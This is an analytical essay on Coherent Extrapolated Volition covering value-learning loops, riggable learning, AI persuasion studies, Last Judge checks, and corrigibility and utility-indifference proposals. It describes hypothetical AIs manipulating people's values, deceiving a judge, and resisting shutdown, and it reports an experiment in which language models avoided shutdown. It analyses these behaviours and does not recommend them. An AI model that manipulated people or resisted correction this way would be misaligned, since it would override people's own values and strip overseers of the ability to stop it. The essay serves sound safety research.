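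The programmers could start with what people today call reversible or urgent, and let the AI revise those ideas as its estimates improved. This would follow Yudkowsky's method for defining wisdom. In most cases, the AI could also ask the people affected before acting. Neither method determines when the AI has learned enough to act without asking. A commenter in another forum discussion says a full specification of a goal must settle, among other things, how much reflection is enough to lift an instruction such as "don't act yet".

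### From an extrapolated answer to an action

Flint has a more basic doubt, which would remain even if the AI could predict people perfectly. CEV needs a way to make people wiser and an AI that can predict the result. It also needs a rule that connects what the wiser people say or do to the AI's actions, so that those actions are good.

To show that the rule isn't obvious, Flint imagines an AI that works out what a wiser person would dream about at night and acts on those dreams. Hardly anyone would trust it. But dreams and desires both occur in people's minds, and Flint says that writings on CEV haven't explained why an AI should rely on desires. He doesn't consider this objection decisive, but he thinks people can't leave the question to an earlier AI, because that AI would already need a rule for understanding what they had asked it to do.

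A partial answer is that CEV extrapolates a decision. If the question is what code humanity wants run, the wiser people would answer it by choosing some code, whereas their dreams needn't answer any question. Acting on their answer is then fairly simple, since the AI runs the code they choose, but it can do this only once it knows what they would choose. Until then, it has a set of possible answers, each with a probability.

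The obvious interim rule, to do whatever the wiser person would most probably choose, can go badly wrong. Suppose Fred has three boxes this time. Either box A or box B contains a diamond worth 10, and the other contains a bomb worth −100. Box C contains a small gem worth 4. The AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the diamond is in box B. A Fred who knew where everything was would never choose box C, and would most probably choose box B. An AI that followed the rule would therefore give the real Fred box B, which has an expected value of −12, instead of box C, which is worth 4. To choose box C, the AI has to work out what the better-informed Fred would want it to do given that it doesn't know what he knows.

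## What if the AI's actions change the values being extrapolated?

An AI that acts on early estimates of what people want may change what they want. If it builds a road to a remote village, for example, some of the children there will grow up wanting to live in the city. If the AI then estimates again what the villagers want, the result will partly reflect the effects of its own actions.

Yudkowsky left a version of this problem unsolved in his essay. The AI is supposed to change a rule if it predicts that people would later regret it, but what they would regret depends partly on the rules the AI chooses.

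The loop appears when the AI predicts the real future, which is one reason Arbital gives for not simply asking the AI what civilisations would think a thousand years from now. It need not appear when a modelled Fred spends fifty imaginary years growing up, because the programmers can leave the AI out of those years. Unlike order effects in imagined minds, changes to values in the real future happen to actual people, and the AI may have a reason to cause them.

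Modelled people can also be part of a loop if they know about the AI's plans. In Arbital's fallback procedure, the project's contributors vote on everyone's extrapolated answer. A modelled person who worried about that vote might adjust the answer to pass it, so the AI removes the worry before extrapolating the person.

### Loops with no answer, or with two

Suppose Fred is the person in Yudkowsky's banana example, who refuses a banana if he gets one and complains if he doesn't. Let *x* be 1 if the AI gives Fred a banana and 0 if it doesn't, and let *W*(*x*) be what Fred wants once the AI has done *x*. Then *W*(1) = 0 and *W*(0) = 1. An AI that tries to do whatever Fred will want needs an *x* for which *W*(*x*) = *x*, but there isn't one.

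A piano could cause the opposite difficulty. If the AI gives Fred a piano, he learns to play it and would hate to lose it. If it doesn't, he never thinks about pianos and wouldn't want one taking up half the room. Now *W*(1) = 1 and *W*(0) = 0, so Fred will want whichever action the AI takes.

Yudkowsky's iterative method for defining wisdom doesn't help much here. In the banana case it alternates for ever. In the piano case it starts with a Fred who has no piano and stops immediately, so he never gets one, even if he would have loved it.

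Two stable answers may be more dangerous than none, because the AI can pick whichever one suits its other aims. If it found no stable answer, it might stop and call a programmer.

### When learning turns into persuasion

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, gave the formula behind the weighted average of candidate utility functions that Petersen discusses. Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and observes. In simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is

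*V*(*a*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* given *a*) × Σᵤ *P*(*u* is right, given *h*) × *u*(*h*).

Here the agent rates whole histories, and each candidate's probability of being right depends on which history occurs.

The action enters this formula twice. It affects which history occurs, as in any plan. It is also part of *h*, so it can affect which utility function the agent ends up treating as right.

*Value learners and wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's design, explains that a drone delivering a sandwich has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. The post argues that the goal can change only in the ways the probabilities allow, in response to the worry that the AI could wirehead by giving itself an easier goal, as the hedonistic chess player did. Preventing this therefore depends entirely on how the probabilities are written. If they give full weight to what people say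 at the end, the AI can change its goal by changing people.

Suppose an AI can organise the world around autonomy or around comfort. Autonomy is worth 6 if that is what people want, comfort is worth 10 if that is what they want, and the wrong one is worth nothing. The AI thinks people's answer is autonomy with probability 0.7. It can find out the answer and act on it, or it can first run a persuasion campaign that costs 1 and makes the answer comfort with probability 0.95. If the answer after the campaign counts as the right one, the expected values are:

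- finding out the answer: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2
- running the campaign: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 − 1 = 8.8

So the AI persuades people, and it would do so as long as persuading them lowered its score by less than 2.6. Nobody programmed it to prefer comfort, but it scores higher when people ask for comfort.

Suppose instead that the right answer is the one people would have given without the campaign. The campaign can't change that answer, so the best the AI could do after running it is find out the original answer and act on that, which is worth 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. It therefore rejects the campaign. If it ran the campaign and acted on the new answer, the expected value would be only 0.3 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 − 1 = 2.3, assuming that the campaign only moves people towards comfort.

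The campaign might also destroy the evidence of what people originally thought. The AI would then have to guess, and its best guess, autonomy, would be worth 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2. An AI that judges by the original answer therefore has a reason to preserve that evidence.

The programmers could instead rescale the numbers so that the best result is worth 1 under either answer. The AI would no longer gain from moving people towards comfort in particular, but it might still persuade people instead of asking them, because persuasion takes fewer resources. If finding out the answer uses resources worth 0.2 and the campaign uses resources worth 0.02, finding out is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while persuading people and then providing comfort is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

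### Rules against biased learning

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) looked for a condition that would rule out this behaviour. His agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. It already knows that the answer will be "cake". The agent chooses not to ask, because staying undecided and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while asking and then baking one cake scores only 1.

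He first tries a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is right. In the autonomy example, honest inquiry meets this condition. It will move the probability of autonomy from 0.7 to either 1 or 0, but the expected value is still 0.7. The campaign violates the condition because it lowers the expected probability to 0.05.

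But Armstrong found that an agent can get around the condition. Suppose either cakes or deaths are easier to make, and the agent will learn which before it acts. It can make three of the easier thing or one of the other, so it expects to score 1.5. If it then hears a reliable source say that the moral option is the harder one, cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right, so listening doesn't violate the condition. But listening lowers the agent's expected score to 1, so it would rather not listen.

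His stronger condition is that the expected probability must stay the same given any fact *f*:

E[*P*(*u* is right, given *f* and *a*)] = *P*(*u* is right, given *f*).

If asking would show that the easy option is wrong, the agent must already treat it as wrong, and so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops these ideas with the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask first. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so that goal is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1.

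If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. This learning process is *riggable*, because the child can push it towards an easier goal. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, neither choice makes "banker" more likely, so the process is *unriggable*. It is still *influenceable*, because when the parents disagree the result depends on which one the child asks. If the parents always agree, the process is *uninfluenceable*, because the child is only discovering an answer that was already fixed.

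Let *R* be a reward function, which here does the same job as a utility function, and let π be the agent's policy. A process is unriggable if the average

Σₕ *P*(*h* given π) × Σ_R *P*(*R* given *h*) × *R*

is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. It is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule assigns reward functions to possible environments μ, so that

*P*(*R* given *h*) = Σ_μ *P*(*R* given μ) × *P*(μ given *h*).

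The agent's history then matters only as evidence about its environment. For CEV, the environment would include people's minds on some date, and the fixed rule would be the definition of extrapolation.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour.

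Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that gives less reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whatever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would be better for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable learning process never gives up reward in this way. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent do so.

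Unriggable learning, in which the AI's actions can't change the overall chances of each answer about what to value, isn't safe enough for CEV. In one published example, an agent is about to play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gains when its side loses. The process is unriggable because the agent is equally likely to want white or black to win either way. The agent still reverses the reward, because it is easier to lose on purpose than to win. Similarly, an AI might leave the overall chances of each answer unchanged, but influence people to want comfort wherever comfort is easy to provide and autonomy wherever autonomy is easy to provide.

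The partial converse doesn't exclude such behaviour, because the uninfluenceable counterpart may have a strange goal. In the coin-toss version of the career example, when both parents would say "banker", one counterpart has the goal "1.5 times banker minus 0.5 times doctor", which neither parent suggested.

The researchers tested these ideas on simple learning agents in a grid of twelve squares. An agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 for each move. The standard agent learned its goal from the first parent it visited. The comparison agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if that agent had gone straight to her, so it didn't have to visit her when it already knew the answer.

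When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and took the money. It counted this as 4.9 because it treated both goals as equally likely when it had no answer. It scored −0.1 by the correct goal, while the comparison agent scored 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent didn't take the money until it had visited the mother to hear an answer it already knew, which lowered its score by 0.4.

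In principle, CEV could be uninfluenceable, because what people would want might depend only on their minds at the start. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. For example, Yudkowsky's young AI might learn to call the programmer most likely to give a convenient answer. Armstrong also mentions an AI asking leading questions, or asking when people are tired.

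### How far can an AI change people's minds?

The imaginary comfort campaign works better than any real one is likely to at present. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing opinions in written conversations. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

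| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who returned for coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation before the first experiment. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human groups. If that rate held for a population in which 30 per cent supported a policy, and no supporters changed their minds, one conversation each with an AI would raise support to about 64 per cent. That would reverse a majority vote, although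 CEV doesn't simply count votes.

These experiments measured changes in people's opinions about policies immediately after a conversation, which are very different from changes in what people would want after fifty years of growing up. But the effect extends to what people do. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

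Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information more quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing an AI down would therefore reduce this advantage, but it could still talk to everyone at once with the skill of a coached debating champion.

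The explanation is awkward for CEV, because the "knew more" condition also involves giving people more information. But the AI in these experiments was arguing for one side, and it could presumably have moved many of the same people the other way by choosing different facts. If so, neither result is good evidence of what they would think if they knew all the facts.

Extrapolation might undo some persuasion. If someone supports a policy because of a false claim, a better-informed version of that person should stop supporting it. But extrapolation wouldn't necessarily undo a change like Fred's love of the piano, which doesn't depend on any mistake.

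### Values from before or after the action

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from much the same circularity as CEV and suggests avoiding it by separating learning from acting. One AI only builds and reports a model of the world, including its people. It gets its data from many helper AIs that each talk to one person and can't talk to one another, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. A second AI then uses the finished model to act.

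This prevents the learning AI from influencing what it learns, but people would still have talked to the helpers for a long time. Given the effect fourteen minutes can have, the helpers might unintentionally change their users considerably.

Hibbard also specifies whose values the second AI should use. Let *h* be the history up to now, *h*′ a possible later history, and *n* the number of people alive now. Let *u*_d(*s*, *h*′) be the rating from 0 to 1 that person *d*, as he or she is in history *s*, would give to life in *h*′. His first formula averages the ratings of the later people:

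*U*(*h*′) = (1/*n*) × Σ_d *u*_d(*h*′, *h*′).

An AI that follows this formula can get a high score by altering people until they like everything. Hibbard's illustration is an AI that performs brain surgery on the person it is supposed to help. He therefore replaces the first *h*′ with *h*:

*U*(*h*′) = (1/*n*) × Σ_d *u*_d(*h*, *h*′).

The AI now lets a model of each present person explore a simulation of the later world and rate it. Altering the later people doesn't raise the rating unless the present people would approve of the result.

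He also limits the group to people alive now, so the AI gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. He counts anyone in the group who later dies as a rating of 0. Suppose three people would give ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the third person died, leaving them out would raise the average to 0.85, while counting them as 0 lowers it to about 0.57.

Hibbard's raters are ordinary people with their present mistakes, whereas CEV would extrapolate them before asking. He deals with mistakes by having the AI relearn people's values at regular intervals. He thinks it is riskier to keep a utility function that no longer fits a changing humanity than to let the function change, and asks whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to run the world today. The existing members would decide by consensus which new beings to admit to the group.

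An AI that foresaw its own updates would also have an incentive to keep people's values from changing. Suppose people today rate a world of autonomy at 6 and a world of comfort at 1. If the AI leaves them alone, there is a 40 per cent chance that the next generation will prefer comfort, and the AI will then provide it. By today's values, leaving them alone is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. If the AI could make sure that nobody's values changed, and this lowered the value of the outcome by 1, the result would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the AI would try to do it.

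Hibbard recognises the closely related danger that the AI might remove the updates from its own definition, and to prevent this he proposes a design in which the AI models itself. But in this example the AI could leave its definition unchanged and influence people until the updates contained nothing new.

### Four ways to break the loop

Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an AI about a goal in an envelope. If the AI must pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect the goal. If it must pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it must pursue the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the AI on, it can put a note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

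With a dated snapshot, the AI extrapolates people as they were on a certain date, so nothing it does later can change the result. Arbital starts from the people who exist now, partly because this is a simple boundary and they are the ones who can object if the programmers leave them out. But "now" could be when the programmers start work, when they switch the AI on or when it finishes extrapolating. The date has to come before the AI can influence people on purpose, or the AI could change the values it is going to extrapolate.

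Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a snapshot of humanity taken today would include some AI influence. A much earlier snapshot would leave out most people alive today, and there are no records of anyone's mind from that time to extrapolate from. Even with a recent date, the AI would have to work out what people were like from evidence it collected later. People born after the snapshot would count only as far as the people in it cared about them.

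The AI could instead use the answer people would give in a world without the AI. This allows for later births and changes of mind, but the imaginary world would differ more from the real one every year, and within a few generations it would contain different people. Arbital also points out that, without the AI, people might accidentally have "blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. Armstrong and colleagues' method requires the designer to specify what the AI would have done by default. In their grid, the default was to visit the mother, so her answer counted as the correct one, but a different default could have produced a different answer.

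Looking for a stable point means choosing an action that people will endorse after living with its effects. The banana case has no such action, but it may have a stable lottery. If Fred's desire for a banana falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as his chance of getting one rises from 0 to 1, the two are equal at some value in between. Fred will still be annoyed whichever way the lottery turns out. The comfort campaign also leads to a stable point, since most people end up wanting comfort and getting it. So a stable point can still leave people dissatisfied or result from manipulation.

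The last possibility is continual revision, as in Hibbard's design or the version of CEV that keeps running. It lets people correct the AI as they change, but it may give the AI a reason to change them or to stop them changing. Armstrong suggests making the AI indifferent to updates. It would pursue one utility function before an update and another afterwards, and would gain nothing by encouraging or blocking the update. An indifferent AI wouldn't run the campaign in order to change its goal, but it would also have no reason to protect the process if somebody else was manipulating people.

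The table applies these rules to Fred's wishes without extrapolating him, and to the comfort campaign.

| Rule | Banana | Piano | Comfort campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot, or a world without the AI | Fred has no banana, so he gets one and refuses it | Fred has no piano and never gets one | Rejected |
| Stable point | No answer without a lottery | Either answer | Allowed, but so is leaving people alone |
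| Continual revision, judged by later values | Fails either way | Either answer | Chosen |
| Continual revision, judged by present values | The AI gives the banana and then takes it back | Fred never gets one | Rejected, but the AI may try to stop people's values changing |

Extrapolation improves the first row. If Fred knew, before the AI acted, how he would feel in each case, he could decide which annoyance was smaller and whether he would like to become a pianist. His answer wouldn't depend on what the AI did next, so there would be no loop.

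That makes a snapshot the best starting point, if it doesn't have to be permanent. The extrapolated people from the snapshot could decide when the AI should start listening to later generations, and which kinds of influence would disqualify an answer. For example, they might accept changes from schools and friendships, but not from a campaign the AI ran to make its work easier. This fits Yudkowsky's plan to let the people alive today decide whom to include in the next round. The AI would still have to apply the extrapolated people's criteria to kinds of influence that nobody had experienced when the snapshot was taken.

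## When should the result be checked and made binding?

Suppose the AI has extrapolated people as they were on a fixed date and predicted what code they would want run. An error in that prediction has probably done little harm until the code takes over. After that, the successor AI may be too powerful for anyone to stop, so people have to do any checking before the result becomes binding.

### The Last Judge

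Yudkowsky considers letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before launch, but he asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He is certain that even a very good future will contain something that horrifies people today, so horror alone is weak evidence that the extrapolation went wrong.

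Yudkowsky suggests that a Last Judge, chosen by the programmers for tolerance and broad-mindedness, look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. One of his examples shows how hard this decision could be. An AI that extrapolated infants in isolation might turn them into strange super-infants who never become human adults, and a later civilisation might approve. The judge would see bereft parents, read sophisticated philosophical arguments for the policy, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down.

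Suppose 10 per cent of extrapolations are badly wrong. The judge stops nine out of ten of these, but also stops half of the sound ones because they are horrifying to the judge. Only about 2 per cent of the outcomes that pass are then wrong, but five out of six stops are mistakes. Whether the judge is worth having depends on how much harm a stop does, and in particular on whether people can try again.

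Yudkowsky isn't sure that a Last Judge is necessary. His general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Before launch, the programmers should verify that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. Whether someone must also review the outcome is a question he leaves until the theory is further developed. The programmers can test the AI's ability to check before it extrapolates anybody, but a Last Judge can't review the outcome until the AI has produced one. If the AI has already acted on early estimates, the judge's veto comes too late to prevent those actions.

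### Stopping without steering

Yudkowsky says the programmers must not adjust a running extrapolation to get an outcome they prefer, which he regards as taking over the world. But they may refuse to proceed, either by a team vote or by leaving the decision to a Last Judge. He says humanity would then be no worse off than before. That seems right if the AI has done little so far and nobody else is about to launch a worse one.

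However, programmers who repeatedly stop the process can end up steering the outcome. If they reject fifteen designs and launch the sixteenth, they have chosen one of sixteen futures, which is four bits of influence. This is why Yudkowsky sets a limit of about three attempts. He calls anyone who needs more incompetent, even if they save the species. But he allows that continuing might be better than letting humanity perish, so the limit is more a standard for programmers than a strict rule. After a failure, he wants them to rethink their whole strategy, perhaps by extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people instead.

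Arbital gives another reason for a limit. If a project made a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose the programmers think their method of defining volition is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method produces a sound definition 80 per cent of the time, and a bad one 5 per cent of the time. The judge approves all sound definitions and one in ten flawed ones. If the first attempt passes, it is about 88 per cent likely to be sound. If three attempts fail and the fourth passes, the fourth is only about 38 per cent likely to be sound, because the failures suggest that the method is bad. Changing the method before trying again would avoid much of this problem.

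Yudkowsky thinks someone must eventually make the last decision and the AI must be "set irrevocably in motion", after which the programmers have no special role. He doesn't explain at length why the off switch must be removed. One reason might be that whoever holds it could threaten to stop the AI unless it does them a favour.

After an irrevocable launch, people can no longer correct errors that show up only in operation. Yudkowsky replaces the off switch with an escape hatch inside CEV itself, where the AI is supposed to change course if people would object. But if the AI is wrong about what people would object to, it may not change course. In the one-time version of CEV, the escape hatch also remains only if the successor includes it.

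### The temptation to overrule

Arbital describes a conflict between safety and moral hazard, here the temptation to override the result. Suppose the ancient Greeks build an AI that follows CEV. If they look at the outcome, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and stop the AI or put their own values back in. If they refuse to look on principle, an unforeseen flaw may turn their world into paperclips.

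Arbital's suggested compromise is close to the Last Judge. One person looks at the result and answers 1 or 0, and if the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0. This makes it hard for the programmers to steer the next attempt towards an outcome they like, but it also makes debugging hard, because they wouldn't know whether the AI had planned to make paperclips or to do something less extreme, such as abolish private property.

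According to Arbital, a simulated future could contain material that directly damages or manipulates the mind of anyone who inspects it. The judge also can't examine the whole future of humanity, so someone or something has to choose what to show. If the AI chooses and is faulty, it could show the judge only the pleasant parts.

### A vote by the contributors' extrapolated selves

Arbital's staged process addresses a different worry, that a correctly computed result could still horrify the people who paid for and built the AI, as well as their extrapolated selves. For example, perhaps 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would accept a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. The contributors' extrapolated selves check the result, so the contributors needn't look at it themselves. These extrapolated selves vote jointly, weighted by contribution, and may accept or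 reject a result but not amend it. They vote first on the result extrapolated from everyone. If they reject it, they vote on a second one that leaves out the parts of people that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely, and people rethink the project or follow a fallback they agreed on earlier.

The contributors' volition can lead to three outcomes, which by Yudkowsky's method of counting gives it at most 1.6 bits of influence.

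The AI deletes the extrapolated people's worries about the coming vote so that the vote can't alter the earlier result. Suppose these people could predict the vote. They most want plan A, which is worth 10 to them, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the contributors will reject it and leave them with something worth 3. Plan B is worth 8 and is sure to pass. The expected value of choosing A is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, so they choose B. The contributors have then changed the result without rejecting anything, although the vote was meant only to let them stop it.

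Arbital calls this a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory. In that theory, agents choose whole policies and take into account how others predict them. Once the AI has deleted the worry, the extrapolated people choose A, and the contributors' volition judges A itself.

The contributors might act strategically too. If the first result is tolerable and worth 6 to them, but they expect the second to be worth 9, they could reject the first to get the second. The AI therefore excludes their expectations about the second result as well, and asks only whether the first is too horrible to allow, so a tolerable result passes.

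Arbital defines the target as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. These deletions conflict with that definition because the AI knows about the vote. The AI could instead leave the knowledge in place and remove only the concern. But some concerns about a check are moral, not strategic. For example, someone might think it wrong for a small group to have a veto over everyone else. If the AI deletes that thought, it never finds out how many people would reject the procedure.

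Arbital responds to objections to the filter on the second result by arguing that people who would act against others have no grounds to complain when others do the same to them. This doesn't answer someone who cares about everyone and objects to the veto. Arbital also doesn't apply the filter to the contributors, although they could be selfish too.

### A judge who shares the mistake

An extrapolated judge is less likely than a living one to be shocked by a good future, but the same faulty method may have produced both the judge and the result. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes a project that tries to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the extrapolated version a veto, using a method based on a wrong assumption about what a human mind is. The resulting being understands everything, including that it didn't come from a human. It dislikes the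 planned outcome but is even more uncomfortable overruling something humans started, so it approves. The real Steve wouldn't have this scruple, but he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan.

If 10 per cent of extrapolations are badly wrong and an independent judge catches nine out of ten of them, 1 per cent of all extrapolations are wrong and still pass. If half of the errors also affect the judge, who then always approves, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent. Requiring the extrapolated person to endorse the method can make this worse, because the requirement favours minds that can't see the method's flaws.

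The post also describes how people might disable a working switch. If it stopped one launch after another, sensible people might conclude that it was broken, particularly if a rival was about to launch something they knew to be terrible. The post compares an off switch to a seatbelt, which is useful but dangerous for a driver who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

A living judge and an extrapolated one would probably make different mistakes, so using both should catch more errors than using two of the same kind. Using both would also stop more good futures, since either judge could refuse one.

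### Why an AI might not accept a stop

The judge's decision has no effect unless the AI obeys it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates with attempts to correct it. An AI that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to resist correction, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

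An AI running CEV would be uncertain what humanity wants, but Soares and colleagues argue that such uncertainty isn't enough to make an AI accept correction. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, an AI with a faulty definition of volition would accept new evidence about Fred but not a new way of extrapolating his volition. The Last Judge is there partly to catch faults in that definition.

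They also reject adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the off switch, because the AI would still have a reason to look for methods the penalties didn't cover. They compare adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how strong the case is for expecting an AI to resist shutdown. Staying switched on may serve one of an AI's goals, but it needn't serve its goals as a whole, which could include respect for human preferences. An AI with the right definition of CEV would be an example, since stopping would serve its goal whenever people would want it to stop. This offers little reassurance if the definition is wrong.

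Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2 per cent of trials, GPT-5 in 0 per cent and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the task. The results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than from a settled goal that shutdown would frustrate.

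### Making the AI indifferent

Soares and colleagues examine a way to remove the incentive to resist, based on Armstrong's idea of indifference. Let *U*_N be the AI's normal utility function and *U*_S one that rewards shutting down. The AI takes an action *a*, and then someone may press a shutdown button. Its utility is

*U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if someone does,

where

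*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N given no press, and *a*] − E[*U*_S given a press, and *a*].

The term *f*(*a*) compensates the AI for what it loses by stopping. Suppose launching the successor is worth 10, stopping is worth 0, and the judge is 50 per cent likely to say no. Deceiving the judge would reduce the value of a launch to 9 but make approval almost certain. Without compensation, honesty is worth 5 on average and deception almost 9. With compensation, honesty is worth 10 whatever the judge decides, and deception is worth 9, so the AI is honest.

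A fixed reward for stopping wouldn't have the same effect. LessWrong's *Utility indifference* explains that nobody can foresee the AI's best available policies, so nobody can choose a reward in advance that makes stopping and continuing equally valuable to it. The AI would resist the stop if the reward were too small and try to cause it if the reward were too large.

Soares and colleagues prove that their version has a serious defect. The AI won't give up anything, however small, to ensure that the machines or successors it builds obey a command to stop. If it wrote software for heavy construction machinery, for example, it would leave out the shutdown command to save a moment's work, because *f*(*a*) would compensate it for any resulting loss. An initial dynamic that obeyed the judge only because of this compensation might therefore write a successor that obeyed nobody.

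The AI also has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly, because it considers only the cases where nobody presses the shutdown button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It would value watching the toss at 5, but it would value building an arm that presses the button on tails at 10, since the button would then stay unpressed only on heads. An AI like this might take wild gambles with the future and plan to be stopped whenever it lost.

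*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an AI may still avoid reaching the point where someone can press the button, or turn itself into an agent without a button, if the compensation equals what the AI expects once it has reached that point. *Human Control* (2023) finds that indifference guarantees only a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions and may still allow disobedient subagents.

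### Duties and designated channels

*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes an AI that would prefer to keep running but has a duty to shut down when the button is pressed and another not to interfere with the button. Nobody has to balance two utilities. The programmers would have to specify the duties precisely, because the AI would still have a motive to look for loopholes. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under certain conditions, an AI that prefers the future in which nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press. One condition is that the AI cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button, so the theorem doesn't apply to an AI with a duty not to interfere.

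Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes how the AI rates its actions. The AI can refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in some other way. It then rates every action as though it were going to refuse, but gets a small bonus δ for accepting:

rating = (value of the action if the AI refuses updates) + δ if it accepts.

Suppose an AI has to cross a grid where one square may send it a request to shut down. Going straight to the target and refusing the request is worth 10, while taking a detour to disable the request is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the AI rates going straight there and accepting any request highest, at 10.1. Hudson found that this produced the intended behaviour in simple grids, while standard training did not.

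Hudson also defines a "recursively corrigible" goal. An AI with such a goal accepts updates to it and creates only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Indifference failed to provide this property, and the method needs an extension to achieve it. The main theorem applies to goals that place no intrinsic value on which goal the AI has. "Run whatever code humanity would want run" isn't such a goal, because it is partly about what the AI will become. The programmers could perhaps restate it in terms of effects on people, but they would have to show that the restated goal still led the AI to replace itself with the right code.

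In CEV, the AI must accept being stopped but also want to create a successor, and these require different motives. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that changes an AI's utility function. The AI keeps the switch working but tries neither to cause nor to prevent its use. That attitude suits the judge's off switch, but an initial dynamic that was equally indifferent to its own replacement might never write a successor. It has to count installing the right code as success, and the more it values this, the more it loses if the judge refuses.

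One answer is to make approval part of the goal, so that the AI succeeds only if it installs code that the judge has approved without interference from the AI. The AI would then gain nothing from approval it obtained by deception. Interference would have to be defined so that the AI could still explain its plan to the judge.

### May a successor bind all later ones?

The judge might approve a successor with a bill of rights that binds later systems "forever, even if we change our minds later". Yudkowsky thinks people might choose one, and imagines that they would rather destroy themselves than let their descendants permit the worst things. His ban on one-way steps applies to the initial dynamic, so a successor could take one without breaking the ban. But a permanent bill of rights would still let earlier people veto the choices of later generations. Its defence is that extrapolated people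 would write it, and they should be wiser than today's programmers, though perhaps not wiser than everyone who comes after them.

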